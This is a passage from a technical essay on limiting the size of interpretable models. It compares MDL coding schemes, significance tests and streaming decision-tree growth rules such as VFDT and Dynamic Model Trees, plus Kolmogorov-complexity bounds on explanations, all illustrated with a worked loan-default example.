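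Doubling the weight on exceptions fixed both cases. On Endgame it gave a tree with about half as many leaves as C4's and fewer errors. But minimising tree bits + c × exception bits is the same as minimising exception bits + (1/c) × tree bits, so 1/c penalises complexity just as λ does. Quinlan and Rivest admitted that they had "little theory or justification" for any value except 1. For the lender, c = 2 is just enough to justify split B, which then saves 7.92 weighted exception bits and adds 7.91 tree bits.

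They also describe the weight in terms of probability. Choosing a code amounts to stating beliefs in advance, because the builder assigns short messages to the trees they consider likely. Two parameters, r_T and r_D, set how quickly the probability falls as the message about the tree or the message about the exceptions gets longer. Equal values give the plain sum of bits. A very large r_T leads to a single leaf, and a very large r_D leads to a tree with no exceptions, if one exists. The weight c depends on both parameters, so even the simplest version of the method has a setting for tree size, which it fixes at 1.

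### Changing the code

Chris Wallace and Jon Patrick replied to Quinlan and Rivest in *Coding Decision Trees* (1993). They found an error in the derivation that does not affect which tree is chosen, and they proposed two better codes.

Using one bit to mark each node as a split or a leaf wastes space when questions have many possible answers, because the tree then has far more leaves than splits. *Decision Trees / Classification Trees*, a web tutorial on Wallace's approach, gives the efficient lengths as lg m bits for a split and lg(m/(m − 1)) bits for a leaf when every question has m answers. With ten answers per question, an extra question then adds 4.7 bits of markers, compared with 10 under the one-bit code. For trees that mix questions with different numbers of answers, Wallace and Patrick base the length of each node's marker on the number of answers to the question above it. Quinlan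 and Rivest had noticed the same waste and suggested a different remedy.

The other change gives each leaf an estimated probability for each class, in place of a default class and a list of exceptions. These probabilities determine how many bits the labels need. In the tutorial's version, the estimate for a class with k of the leaf's n cases is (k + ½)/(n + 1). If the sender updates this estimate after every case, split A saves 16.2 bits on the labels and split B saves 2.5. Describing either split now takes 6.9 bits, since the leaves no longer need a default class, so the lender still keeps split A and rejects split B.

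A smaller change to the code reverses the decision on split A. Quinlan and Rivest point out that when a yes/no question leads to two leaves, the second leaf's default class must be the opposite of the first's, because otherwise the question would be useless. The sender could therefore leave out the second default and save a bit, though they didn't pursue this idea. Both sides of split A have the default "repay", so the shorter code can't describe it. The lender would lose a split that separates a 40 per cent risk from one of 8.75 per cent, which matters if the lender sets interest rates by risk but not if it only wants yes/no predictions.

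For a numerical attribute, the builder must also decide how many cut-points to allow. Suppose that split A depends on how many days an applicant has lived at their address, and that all 1,000 applicants have different values. The sender now has to state the cut-point as well as the attribute. In their experiments, Quinlan and Rivest used lg n bits to pick one of n recorded values, which is 10.0 bits here. Describing A then takes 17.9 bits in total, slightly more than the 17.7 it saves, so adding A would lengthen the message. They also suggest choosing from only about √n evenly spaced values, which halves the 10.0 bits to 5.0. The total for A is then well below what it saves, as long as one of those values is close to the best cut-point.

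The tutorial describes a third code, which favours cuts near the middle. Splitting the cases at the median takes one bit, splitting off a quarter takes three, and splitting off one case in 32 takes nine. A lender who adopts this code therefore needs more bits to isolate small groups, an effect the lender may not have intended. Quinlan and Rivest found it hard to tell their own cut-point codes apart by performance, so test results may not show which code to use.

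### Pruning with MDL

*MDL-based Decision Tree Pruning* (Mehta, Rissanen and Agrawal, 1995) applies the principle to a tree that CART has already grown. The program works up from the leaves and, at each split, compares the description length of the branch with that of a single leaf.

They measure fit by counting errors instead of exception bits. The program goes through the cases in a leaf in order, predicts each one from those before it, and counts the mistakes. It then adds the length of the splits' description, in nats. To justify adding the two, they construct a code in which each extra error lengthens the message by a fixed amount. Under this rule, the lender would prune both A and B, since neither prevents an error.

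Each numerical cut-point adds a fixed amount, q, to the description length. The size of q depends on how precisely the sender states the cut-point. Ideally q would vary from split to split, but for practical reasons Mehta and colleagues use one value throughout. They compared error rates on test data for q = 1, 2, 4 and 6. On the Letter data set, the error rate rose from 15.8 per cent at q = 1 to 22.3 per cent at q = 6, and on Vehicle it rose from 29.3 to 33.7 per cent. The best value on Diabetes was 4, but they chose 1 for every data set.

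Choosing q amounts to tuning, because q plays much the same role as CART's α. In a large tree of yes/no questions, the markers for an extra split add about 1.4 nats to the description length. If each error counts as 1, a numerical split has to prevent about 2.4 errors at q = 1 and 7.4 at q = 6. Mehta and colleagues chose q once, whereas CART sets α separately for each data set.

A single value worked well enough on all seven data sets, with an error rate within one percentage point of the best of the four methods compared. The trees were significantly smaller than those from pessimistic pruning or from C4.5, the successor to C4. CART's pruning gave the smallest trees, but it took nearly ten times as long because of cross-validation.

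### Prequential codes and rule lists

The codes so far have two parts, one for the model and one for the data. A prequential code (short for "predictive sequential") omits a leaf's default rate and its number of exceptions. Instead, the sender and receiver agree in advance on a way to predict each label from the labels before it, and the sender uses −lg p bits to encode a label that was predicted with probability p.

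The usual method starts the count for each class at one, as if one case of each had already been seen. The first applicant then has a predicted default risk of one half, so either outcome takes one bit to encode. If one of the first nine applicants defaults, the predicted risk for the tenth is (1 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 2/11. Encoding a default would then take 2.5 bits, and encoding a repayment would take 0.3. The total doesn't depend on the order of the applicants. For two classes, it is exactly L(n, k, n), Quinlan and Rivest's formula with b set to n.

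For the lender's undivided leaf, the total is 474.4 bits. If both sides had known from the start that the default rate was 10 per cent, it would have been 469.0. The extra 5.4 bits, called the regret, come from having to learn the rate along the way, and they act as the penalty for that parameter. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* why coding the data this way can be preferable to using a two-part code. Two-part codes are generally longer than necessary, and a builder who uses one for a model with numerical parameters must decide how precisely to state them, which affects the balance between size and fit.

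In *Interpretable multiclass classification by MDL-based rule lists*, Proença and van Leeuwen (2019) use a prequential code for the labels in Classy, a program that builds rule lists in which each rule gives a probability for every class. They still need a code for the list itself, which states the number of rules, the number of conditions in each rule and the attribute in each condition. They encode the numbers of rules and conditions with Rissanen's code for whole numbers, which has no upper limit and uses more bits for larger numbers, with 1.5 bits for 1 and 4.5 bits for 4.

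The example sorts 101 animals into seven classes using 35 yes/no attributes. Classy found four rules, which test in turn whether the animal lacks a backbone, doesn't breathe, has feathers or gives no milk. The list classes any remaining animal as a mammal. Encoding the list takes 31.1 bits and encoding the classes with its help takes 110.4, for a total of 141.5. Without any rules, the classes would take about 255 bits. The list classifies about 87 per cent of new animals correctly.

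Proença and van Leeuwen compared Classy, without tuning, to tuned versions of other methods on 17 data sets. Here are four of the results, with the number of rules (or leaves, for a tree) followed by the accuracy. C5.0 is a newer version of C4.5.

| Data set | Classy | CART | C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 9; 98% | 24; 92% | 42; 94% |
| Waveform | 25; 75% | 46; 76% | 81; 76% |
| Pendigits | 78; 92% | 66; 92% | 266; 96% |
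| Chessbig | 195; 50% | 118; 49% | 2,874; 78% |

Classy used significantly fewer conditions than C5.0 overall, and most differences in predictive performance between Classy and the other rule and tree methods weren't statistically significant. Proença and van Leeuwen also report a correlation of −0.92 between the relative size of the compressed training data and AUC on new data, which they take as support for MDL. This seems to be weaker evidence than they suggest, because the correlation is across data sets. Labels that are easy to predict are also easy to compress, so a strong correlation would appear even if MDL often chose the wrong size for a particular data set.

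They call Classy "virtually parameter-free". Its one setting is the pool of candidate rules, which they limited to rules with at most four conditions and at least 5 per cent support in a class, partly to keep each run under ten minutes. Changing the 5 per cent threshold made little difference on most data sets, but on Chessbig a lower threshold gave many more rules and better predictions. Classy adds rules one at a time, choosing the one that saves the most bits per case covered. Choosing the rule with the largest total saving instead gave a lower AUC on 15 of the 17 data sets, even though the definition of description length was the same.

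### How much the code matters

*Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length* (Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues, 2025) compares two description lengths on the same tasks. The existing one adds the number of terms in the rules to the number of errors, so one term counts as much as one error. The alternative is a version of Wallace's approach, which builds explicit prior beliefs into the message. It is the full length of a message containing the rules, their reliability and the examples.

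On 30 standard tasks, Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the codes. The fuller code did better when examples were few or unbalanced. With 20 or 50 training examples in varying proportions of positive and negative, it was significantly more accurate in 11 of 12 settings. It also did better at all eight training sizes they tried, by 6.8 percentage points with a single example. The choice of code therefore seems to matter most for small groups and rare outcomes, and loan defaults are often both. The fuller code still has a setting to choose, because the user has to say in advance how reliable the rules are likely to be. Sharma and colleagues suspect that their choice was too optimistic for noisy data, where their method had no advantage.

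*Learning Decision Trees as Amortized Structure Inference* (2025) uses code lengths to set an ordinary penalty per split. The penalty is log 4 + log(number of features) + log(number of thresholds), with log 4 included because each extra split multiplies the number of possible tree shapes by about four. For the lender's 30 yes/no attributes, this comes to 6.9 bits, the same as under the tutorial's code. This is probably the most practical use of MDL for someone who needs a starting value for λ and has too little data for cross-validation.

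Yang and van Leeuwen (2024), in *Conditional Density Estimation with Histogram Trees*, give the best evidence that the MDL penalty on model size keeps out noise. Their trees predict a number, such as a medical bill, and show a histogram of likely values at each leaf. When the researchers added up to 20 irrelevant features to each of 14 data sets, the MDL trees almost never split on them, while CART and another tree method did so much more often. The MDL trees were also smaller on most of the data sets.

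Yang and van Leeuwen write that MDL leaves no regularization setting to tune, but their encoding includes a constant, C, that sets how finely the search for cut-points begins. They also encode whole numbers differently from Classy. Both methods use Rissanen's constant of about 2.865, but Classy adds its logarithm, 1.5 bits, while the formula printed for the histogram trees adds the full 2.865. An extra split requires encoding two more whole numbers, so by that formula it adds 2.7 bits more to the description length than it would under Classy's.

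None of these codes measures how hard the model is for a person to read, and like BIC they let the model keep growing as records accumulate. Classy's list for the chessbig dataset, which has 28,056 cases, contains 195 rules, far more than the 10 or so that Angelino and colleagues consider readable. The bits saved by each of those rules justify including it, so keeping a list readable still requires a cap on the number of rules.

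## When is the evidence for a new split strong enough?

A significance test measures how easily chance could produce a split. The lender assumes that an attribute is unrelated to repayment, then calculates the p-value, the probability that the attribute would still separate the applicants at least as well as it does in the records. To limit the model's growth, the lender accepts a split only if its p-value is below a chosen significance level, usually 5 per cent.

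If we shuffled the 1,000 outcomes and gave one to each applicant, split B's group of 10 would get one default on average. It would get four or more in about 1.2 per cent of shuffles, so B's p-value is 0.012. Split A's group of 40 would get 16 or more defaults in about one shuffle in four million, so A's p-value is about 0.0000003. Both splits pass at the 5 per cent level.

CHAID (chi-squared automatic interaction detection), which Gordon Kass published in 1980, is one of the oldest programs to grow trees this way. It uses the chi-squared test, a quick approximation to the shuffling. If an attribute, such as occupation, has several categories, CHAID first merges those whose default rates don't differ significantly. It then splits the leaf on the attribute with the smallest p-value, and stops when no p-value is small enough.

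Merging categories gives an attribute more chances to appear predictive, since five occupations can form two groups in 15 ways. CHAID therefore multiplies the p-value by the number of possible groupings. A yes/no attribute has only one possible grouping, so CHAID leaves its p-value unchanged, however many other attributes the lender has tried.

### Searching 30 attributes

The lender has 30 attributes, which changes what B's p-value means. If none were related to repayment and all were independent of each other, a program that tested each at the 5 per cent level and reported only the best would make a false discovery with probability 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79 per cent. Each test is valid by itself, but it is a mistake to judge the highest of 30 scores as if it were the only one. A program makes the same mistake if it picks the best of many cut-points or subtrees and ignores how many it tried.

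The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. A's p-value becomes 0.000008 and still passes. B's becomes 0.37, so the lender rejects B. Multiplying by 30 adds lg 30 on a logarithmic scale, which is the number of bits that a description length includes for naming the attribute.

Conditional inference trees (CTree) apply the correction as they grow. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis (2004), in *Unbiased recursive partitioning*, write that programs that search every possible split, such as CART, overfit and favour attributes with many possible splits. Among 1,000 applicants, income can have 999 cut-points and therefore 999 chances to produce a good split by luck, while a yes/no attribute has one. Pruning fixes the overfitting but not the bias, so a pruned tree can still make income look more important than it is.

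CTree avoids this by choosing the attribute before it looks for a cut-point. At each leaf, it tests every attribute as a whole for association with the outcome and corrects for the number of attributes. If any attribute passes, CTree selects the one with the smallest p-value and then searches for its best cut-point. If none passes, CTree does not split the leaf. Zeileis, Hothorn and Hornik call this stopping rule "statistically motivated and intuitive".

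Whether the evidence for B is strong enough still depends on how the program calculates the p-value. CTree's tests rely on large-sample approximations, as Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2021) point out in *Tree-Values*. By chance alone, we would expect only one default in B's group, and the chi-squared approximation is poor for expected counts that small. Here are the p-values from three tests, including the likelihood-ratio test, which uses twice the gain in log-likelihood.

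| Test | Split A | Split B | Split B, corrected for 30 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling, calculated exactly | 0.0000003 | 0.012 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0000002 | 0.012 | 0.36 |
| Chi-squared | 0.0000000001 | 0.0015 | 0.045 |

Under the chi-squared test, B still passes at the 5 per cent level after the correction. A lender who tests groups as small as 10 people should therefore calculate the p-value from shuffling exactly, which is easy for a yes/no attribute.

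Testing during growth can also reject a question that is useful mainly because of the question below it, like the loan-size question. Neufeld and colleagues simulated data in which the true tree had three levels, and in some versions the second-level split made little difference by itself. In those versions, CTree tended to stop after one split, so it found fewer of the larger third-level differences than CART did.

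### Testing a tree that already exists

CART doesn't attach p-values to its splits, and calculating them afterwards in the ordinary way gives misleading results. CART chose the groups because their outcomes differed, so a test on the same outcomes will seem to confirm the difference. Neufeld and colleagues measured the effect in simulations with 200 cases and ten attributes. Ordinary 95 per cent confidence intervals for the difference between the two sides of a split contained the true difference 83 per cent of the time at the top of the tree, and only 41 per cent of the time at the second level.

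An analyst can avoid this by growing the tree on half the data and testing it on the other half, but the tree then misses more real splits. *Tree-Values* instead uses all the data for both steps and corrects for the selection. It compares the observed difference only with differences that would have led CART to make the same split.

Split B gives a simplified example. Suppose the best of the other 29 attributes has a p-value of 0.048. B then needed a p-value below 0.048 to be selected. Among useless attributes with p-values below 0.048, one in four (0.012 ÷ 0.048) would have a p-value of 0.012 or lower, so B's selection is weak evidence that it predicts anything.

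The condition is more complicated for a real tree, because CART also had to choose every split above the one in question and keep it during pruning. Neufeld and colleagues vary the difference between the two groups, hold everything else about the data fixed, and find the differences for which CART would still produce the same groups. In an example with 100 cases, these ranged from −19.8 to −1.8 and from 0.9 to 34.9. Zero is in neither range, since CART would not separate these groups if their averages were equal. The p-value comes from a normal distribution restricted to those ranges. In the simulations, the resulting confidence intervals contained the true difference about 95 per cent of the time at every level of the tree.

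These intervals can be extremely wide when the pattern is weak, because a small change in the data would then produce a different tree. In *Inference with Randomized Regression Trees*, Bakshi, Huang and colleagues (2024) get much narrower intervals by adding random noise to the score of each possible split while the tree is growing. With a small amount of noise, their trees predicted about as well as ordinary ones. A method that instead divided the information between growing and testing the tree gave intervals nearly twice as wide at similar predictive accuracy. The drawback for a lender is that the noise can decide between two attributes with close scores, so the reason a question is in the tree may be partly random.

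Both methods assume that the outcome is a number with normally distributed errors, such as calorie intake, so they don't fit yes/no outcomes such as whether a loan is repaid. *Classification Trees with Valid Inference via the Exponential Mechanism* (2025) extends the randomised approach to classification trees. Nakamura (2026), in *Selective Inference for CART with Binary Outcomes*, gives an exact test for yes/no outcomes that doesn't need added noise. It works like the shuffled cards, but counts only the shuffles after which CART would have chosen the same split and the same questions above it. There are usually too many of these shuffles to list, so a program samples them by swapping outcomes between cases.

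The test often fails to confirm real splits in small data sets. Nakamura simulated data sets of 400 cases with a true difference in risk of 40 percentage points at the third level of the tree, which is larger than the 31 points between split A's two groups. When CART found the right split, the test confirmed it 51 to 71 per cent of the time. But CART often missed it, so only 11 to 21 per cent of the data sets produced a confirmed split. Running the sampling five times as long hardly helped. A high p-value deep in a small tree is therefore weak evidence against a split, and a lender who deletes every unconfirmed split will lose many good ones.

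### Real gains that aren't worth reading

A low p-value can come from a strong pattern or from a lot of data. Suppose the lender has 100,000 applicants in a leaf, and an attribute divides them into two equal halves with default rates of 9.5 and 10.5 per cent. The p-value is about 0.00000014, lower than split A's, so the lender can be almost certain that the difference is real. But the new split moves the estimated risk by only half a percentage point either way, compared with 30 points for the people split A isolates. Few readers would want an extra question for so small a change.

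With enough data, even a tiny gain will pass a stricter significance level, just as it will eventually pass BIC. The lender therefore also needs a minimum size for the gain, such as a smallest difference in default rates or a fixed penalty per leaf.

Trees can also grow with the data without becoming much more accurate. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity* (1997), Oates and Jensen measured tree size for 19 data sets and five pruning methods, including CART's pruning and an MDL method, starting with 5 per cent of the training data and adding 5 per cent at a time. For each data set, they found the point where accuracy came within 1 per cent of its final level, then checked whether the tree kept growing beyond it.

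With the default pruning in C4.5, accuracy levelled off early on 16 of the 19 data sets, but the tree kept growing on all 16, often at a close to linear rate. Stopping where accuracy levelled off made the trees 38 per cent smaller on average and reduced accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. The smaller tree was more accurate on eight of the 16 data sets and less accurate on the other eight.

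Discarding data at random worked so well for getting a readable tree because much of the extra growth was noise. *Building simple models* (Jensen, Oates and Cohen, 1997) attributes this growth to a failure to correct for comparing many subtrees. A larger data set produces more leaves, and at each leaf the program searches another set of attributes and may find a split that looks good by chance. With the correction, the trees had little or no excess structure.

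This result doesn't cover the leaf of 100,000 applicants, where the difference is real and would survive any correction. A split can also be useful without changing accuracy. Split A prevents no errors, so it would count as excess structure in a study of accuracy, but it shows the lender which 40 applicants are more than four times as likely to default as the rest. Larger data sets also sometimes justify larger trees. An earlier study by Jason Catlett found that trees built from extremely large data sets were more accurate than trees built from half as much data.

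### Trees that learn from a stream

So far the lender has had a fixed set of records. If it instead updates its tree as loans are repaid or go bad, it has to decide when it has seen enough loans to justify a new split, and may have to decide again the next day. The best-known method for this is the Hoeffding tree, which Pedro Domingos and Geoff Hulten introduced in 2000 in a program called VFDT (Very Fast Decision Tree).

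VFDT takes its name for the tree from an inequality about averages. Take n independent values that all lie within a range R. With probability at least 1 − δ, their average exceeds the true mean by no more than

√(R² × ln(1/δ) ÷ 2n).

This margin shrinks as n grows, and a smaller δ makes it wider. Each leaf of the tree keeps a running count of outcomes for every answer to every question, so the program doesn't have to store the applicants. The program periodically calculates how much splitting on each attribute would reduce entropy. If the best attribute beats the second best by more than the margin, the leaf splits.

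With two outcomes, R is one bit. Split A reduces entropy by 0.0192 bits per applicant and split B by 0.0046, so A leads by 0.0146. If δ is one in ten million, a common default, the margin at 1,000 applicants is 0.090. The margin doesn't fall below A's lead until about 38,000 applicants have reached the leaf.

A leaf with two equally good attributes would never split, so VFDT also has a tie threshold, τ (tau). As *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift* (2026) describes it, the leaf splits once the margin is smaller than τ, even if the leading attribute is ahead by less than the margin. At the common setting of 0.05, this happens after about 3,200 applicants. For the lender, the tie threshold triggers the split long before the inequality would. It would also split a leaf in which all 30 attributes were useless, since one of them will nearly always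 show some gain by luck.

Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022), in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, object that VFDT can grow indefinitely and never revisits an old split. Later versions add detectors for changes in the data or grow replacement branches alongside the old ones, but both can make it harder to see why the tree changed.

### Testing the same leaf repeatedly

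The statistical guarantee behind VFDT has two faults. One is that it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to averages, whereas entropy and the Gini index are curved functions of the default rate. Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026) point this out in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference*, but other researchers had already dealt with it by measuring splits by their errors or by using a more general inequality.

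The second fault remained in all of these versions. The inequality holds when the number of applicants is fixed in advance, but the program keeps checking and splits the first time the test passes. Each check gives a useless attribute another chance to pass. If a lender tests one useless attribute at the 5 per cent level at ten evenly spaced times, the chance of at least one false pass is about 19 per cent. If the lender never stops testing, a false pass is certain eventually.

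Amoukou and colleagues replace the test with a bet. The existing leaf and a version of it with the candidate split both predict each new applicant's outcome before it is known. An imaginary bettor starts with one unit of money and bets part of it that the split version will predict better. Suppose the leaf predicts a 10 per cent risk, the split version predicts 40 per cent for an applicant in A's group, and the loss is the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

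| Outcome | Leaf's loss | Split version's loss | Improvement | Money after staking half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.45 | × 1.225 |
| Repayment | 0.01 | 0.16 | −0.15 | × 0.925 |

The bettor's money grows by an average of 4.5 per cent per applicant if the true default rate in A's group is 40 per cent, and shrinks by an average of 4.5 per cent if the true rate is 10 per cent. If the odds are unfavourable every time, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks. The lender can therefore check the money after every applicant and split the leaf as soon as it reaches 20 units.

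The program runs one bet for each candidate and divides the permitted error rate among them. If it divided 5 per cent equally among the lender's 30 attributes, each bet would have to reach 600 units. At the rates in the lending example, split A would need at least 2,950 applicants to reach 600, even if the bettor staked everything each time. It would actually need more, because the 5 per cent has to cover every leaf the tree will ever have.

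Amoukou and colleagues report that the new trees were substantially smaller than Hoeffding trees and predicted better on several changing data streams. Their method also lets the user set a minimum improvement for each split. The error rate limits how often the tree splits on a gain that isn't real, and the minimum improvement rules out real gains that are too small to justify another split.

A weakness for lenders is that the test can support a split that no longer helps. It tests the claim that the split version never has an advantage, so disproving that claim shows only that the split helped at some point, possibly during a recession that has since ended. Amoukou and colleagues also tried testing for an average advantage over the whole period, but preferred the first test because the average made the tree split later and predict less well.

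### Dynamic Model Trees

Haug and colleagues drop Hoeffding's inequality and the usual measures of how mixed a leaf is. Their paper lists online credit scoring among its applications. Each leaf of a Dynamic Model Tree has a small logistic regression instead of a single default rate. The regression adds up weighted attributes and turns the total into a probability. The program also keeps a regression at every question higher up and continues to update it after the split, so that it can later check whether the branch below is still useful.

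The design requires consistency with parent splits, which means that a split must not increase the tree's estimated loss (here, the negative log-likelihood). It also requires model minimality, which means that if two versions of the tree have the same loss, the program must keep the one with fewer parameters. A program that follows both rules has to remove splits as well as add them.

It therefore calculates three gains, each of which is the loss before a change minus the loss after it.

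| Possible change | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Split a leaf | The leaf's formula | The formulas of the two new leaves |
| Replace a question and the branch below it | The formulas of all the leaves in the branch | The formulas of the two new leaves |
| Turn a branch back into a leaf | The formulas of all the leaves in the branch | The formula kept at the top of the branch |

The first property holds because the tree's loss is the sum of its leaves' losses, so a split with gain G lowers the total by exactly G, and the program never makes a split with a negative gain. If both ways of removing a branch have a positive gain and turning it into a leaf gains at least as much as the other, the program turns it into a leaf, because that leaves the smaller tree. Removing branches also lets the tree adapt when borrowers' behaviour changes. Once an old question stops reducing the loss,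 the third gain can rise above zero, and the program then removes the question without a separate program to detect the change.

In practice the program can't train two new formulas for every candidate split. Instead, it estimates the loss of each new formula by adjusting the current one a single step toward a better fit for that group, so the two properties hold only as far as these estimates are accurate. It also stores only a limited number of candidates, by default three times the number of attributes.

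A gain barely above zero is weak evidence, so Haug and colleagues add a threshold based on AIC. For two models, exp((AIC of the new model − AIC of the old model) ÷ 2) indicates how probable it is that the old model is really the better one, relative to the new. The program makes the change only if this figure is at most ε (epsilon), which the user sets. A split replaces one formula with two, so it adds k parameters, where k is the number in a single formula. The condition exp(k − G) ≤ ε then becomes

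G ≥ k − log ε.

The recommended ε is 10e-8, or one in ten million, and its natural logarithm is −16.1. If each leaf had only a constant default rate, k would be 1 and the threshold would be 17.1 nats, compared with 1 nat for AIC alone. Split A gains only 13.3 nats from 1,000 applicants, so the leaf would not be split. At the same rates, split A would reach the threshold at about 1,290 applicants and split B at about 5,400.

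| Growth rule | Applicants needed before split A passes |
|---|---|
| VFDT, by Hoeffding's inequality | about 38,000 |
| VFDT, by the tie threshold | about 3,200 |
| Betting test, 5 per cent shared by 30 attributes | at least 2,950 |
| Dynamic Model Tree, constant leaves | about 1,290 |

The Dynamic Model Tree is the quickest of these, but its threshold has no guarantee about repeated testing. This should seldom matter with ε this small, since a gain of 17.1 nats corresponds to a p-value of about 0.000000005 in a single test. It would matter more if a user raised ε to make the tree respond faster.

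The same threshold makes questions hard to remove, so one that has stopped helping can stay in the tree for a long time. Turning a two-leaf branch back into one leaf saves a parameter, so by the same formula the single leaf must be ahead by 15.1 nats before the program prunes the branch. Haug and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold relaxes model minimality, but argue that a tree that keeps changing with noise may be as undesirable as one that is too complex.

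### Fewer splits, longer formulas

Haug and colleagues tested the method on 13 streams, ten of them from real sources such as electricity prices, flight delays and a bank's marketing calls. The model predicted each small batch before learning from it. The researchers scored the predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged cases that are right with the share of true cases that the model flags. These are the averages across all the streams.

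| Model | F1 | Splits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Tree | 0.78 | 17.7 | 290 |
| VFDT with a naive Bayes model in each leaf | 0.77 | 678.8 | 14,731 |
| FIMT-DD, an earlier model tree | 0.74 | 22.2 | 337 |
| EFDT, a Hoeffding tree that revisits its splits | 0.73 | 27.0 | 55 |
| VFDT | 0.70 | 188.5 | 378 |
| HT-Ada, a Hoeffding tree that detects changes | 0.69 | 47.6 | 103 |

The Dynamic Model Tree has the highest F1 and the fewest splits. Among the single trees, it also came first or second on every stream with a known change in the data, and it usually recovered faster after the change. The paper has no significance tests, because shuffling a stream to repeat the experiment would alter the changes under study, so the tree's 0.01 lead in F1 over the second model means little. The difference in size is much clearer. On Hyperplane, an artificial stream, the tree averaged 2.2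 splits and an F1 of 0.84, compared with 277.9 splits and 0.65 for VFDT.

Hyperplane suits the method unusually well because a single weighted sum can separate its two classes at any given moment. More generally, the leaf formulas replace some of the missing splits. In the lending example, a leaf's formula could give split A's attribute a weight, and the tree would not need to split on it. Haug and colleagues allow for this by counting a formula as one extra split when there are two classes, and as one per class when there are more. On a stream of poker hands with nine classes, the count stayed at 9 throughout. That is the count for one formula and no splits, so the tree was just a logistic regression.

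Counting parameters instead of splits changes the ranking. EFDT has 55 parameters on average and the Dynamic Model Tree has 290, because each formula in the Dynamic Model Tree needs a weight for every attribute. Haug and colleagues consider splits the more reliable guide and argue that the weights can help explain individual predictions. Whether this holds for a lender with 30 attributes depends on the reader. An analyst may prefer two formulas to a tree with 20 questions, but a rejected applicant can follow four yes/no questions more easily than a sum of 30 weighted terms.

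### Explaining each change

A model that keeps learning can be simple at any given time, yet its changes over a year can be confusing. Haug and colleagues argue that people should be able to understand each change to the model as well as its current form. They want to be able to answer questions such as "Why have you split this node at time step u?" Ideally, the answer would connect the change to an event in the world.

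This demand is reasonable in lending. Two people with the same income, job and payment history may apply a month apart and get different decisions because the tree gained a question in between. The current tree explains the second decision, but explaining why the two decisions differ requires a record of the change.

Dynamic Model Trees make part of such a record easy to keep. Whenever the program adds or removes a question, the lender can note the date, the gain in log-likelihood and the threshold it passed. There is a weaker justification for a question that a Hoeffding tree added through its tie threshold, because the tree added it once the margin of error was small enough, whether or not it was better than the alternatives.

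A gain of 17.2 nats measures how much the split improves the model's fit. It doesn't show whether borrowers started defaulting because a local employer closed, because the lender began advertising to different people, or because somebody changed how the branch records missed payments. The lender has to find the cause separately, and may then have a reason to reject the split even though it passed the test.

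The threshold also applies only to changes in the tree's questions. The program adjusts the weights in its formulas with every batch of data, however weak the evidence, and these adjustments can move an applicant from acceptance to refusal even when the questions stay the same. To explain every change that affects a decision, the lender would have to save the weights too, or update them only at set dates and publish what changed.

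## How much accuracy or fidelity is lost by staying small?

A limit on size can make a model less accurate or a surrogate less faithful. The trade-off curve shows how much is lost for one kind of model, such as decision trees with a limited number of leaves, but another kind might do better at the same size. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) studies the smallest loss possible for an explanation of a given length, whatever its form.

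### The shortest possible explanation

Rao measures size by Kolmogorov complexity so that explanations of every form can be compared. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function g, written K(g), is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that matches g's output on every input. Switching to another programming language changes K(g) by at most a constant. No program can calculate K(g) in general, so it is useful for proving theorems but can't be used to measure a lender's tree. The codes used for minimum description length give only an upper limit on K(g).

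For a model f, Rao defines two functions:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any explanation with K(g) ≤ k,

κ_f(δ) = the smallest k that allows an error of at most δ.

Error here is the distance between the explanation's outputs and the model's, so it measures lost fidelity. The functions ε_f and κ_f describe the same curve, because ε_f(k) ≤ δ exactly when k ≥ κ_f(δ), a relationship Rao calls duality.

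The trade-off between size and error is easier to see when size is measured in leaves rather than bits. For the earlier model that refuses only the 40 applicants in split A's group, the smallest error a surrogate can achieve is 0.04 with one leaf and zero with two. An analyst therefore needs one leaf to keep the error within 0.05 and two to keep it within 0.01.

Rao's complexity gap theorem says that if K(g) is smaller than K(f) by more than a constant, g must differ from f on at least one input. If g agreed with f everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g). A perfect explanation therefore needs K(f) bits, which may be far fewer than the model's own code takes up. A neural network with a million weights might behave exactly like a tree with four questions, which would then be a short and perfect explanation.

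At the other extreme, a model gives a random yes or no for each possible input. The lender's 30 yes/no attributes have about a billion combinations, so a typical model of this kind takes about a billion bits to describe. Rao's proof shows that an explanation up to about 18 per cent of that length will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the inputs. Rao claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full length, which is too strong. A table with the right answers for the first 60 per cent of combinations, and "yes" for the rest, is 40 per cent shorter and wrong about only 20 per cent. A model with no pattern has no good short explanation, but the error still falls gradually as the explanation grows.

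### More inputs, or a smaller neighbourhood

Rao also examines how the length needed grows with the number of inputs, d. Take a model whose inputs each run from 0 to 1, and whose output changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two cases. An explanation can divide the space of possible cases into small cubes and state one output for each. To keep the error within δ, it needs a length of at most the order of

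(L/δ)^d × log(L/δ).

With L = 1 and δ = 0.1, this construction takes 5 intervals for one input, 64 squares for two inputs and about a trillion cubes for ten.

The formula shows how many bits are enough, which may be far more than a particular model needs. For example, the average of ten inputs is just as smooth, but a program can compute it in one line. Some models do need explanations whose length grows exponentially with d, such as a model with a bump or a dip chosen at random for every cube. Rao also gives a lower limit meant to hold for every smooth model, but it fails for a model that always gives the same output, which has a perfect explanation a few bits long. Even if the limit were right, it would only require the length to grow in proportion to d.

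Real cases also tend to occupy a small part of the space. For example, income, rent and loan size rise together, so few applicants combine a very low income with a very large loan. Rao proves that the exponent for average error depends on the dimension of the region where the cases lie. If records with 1,000 attributes lie close to a ten-dimensional surface, the exponent is 10 instead of 1,000.

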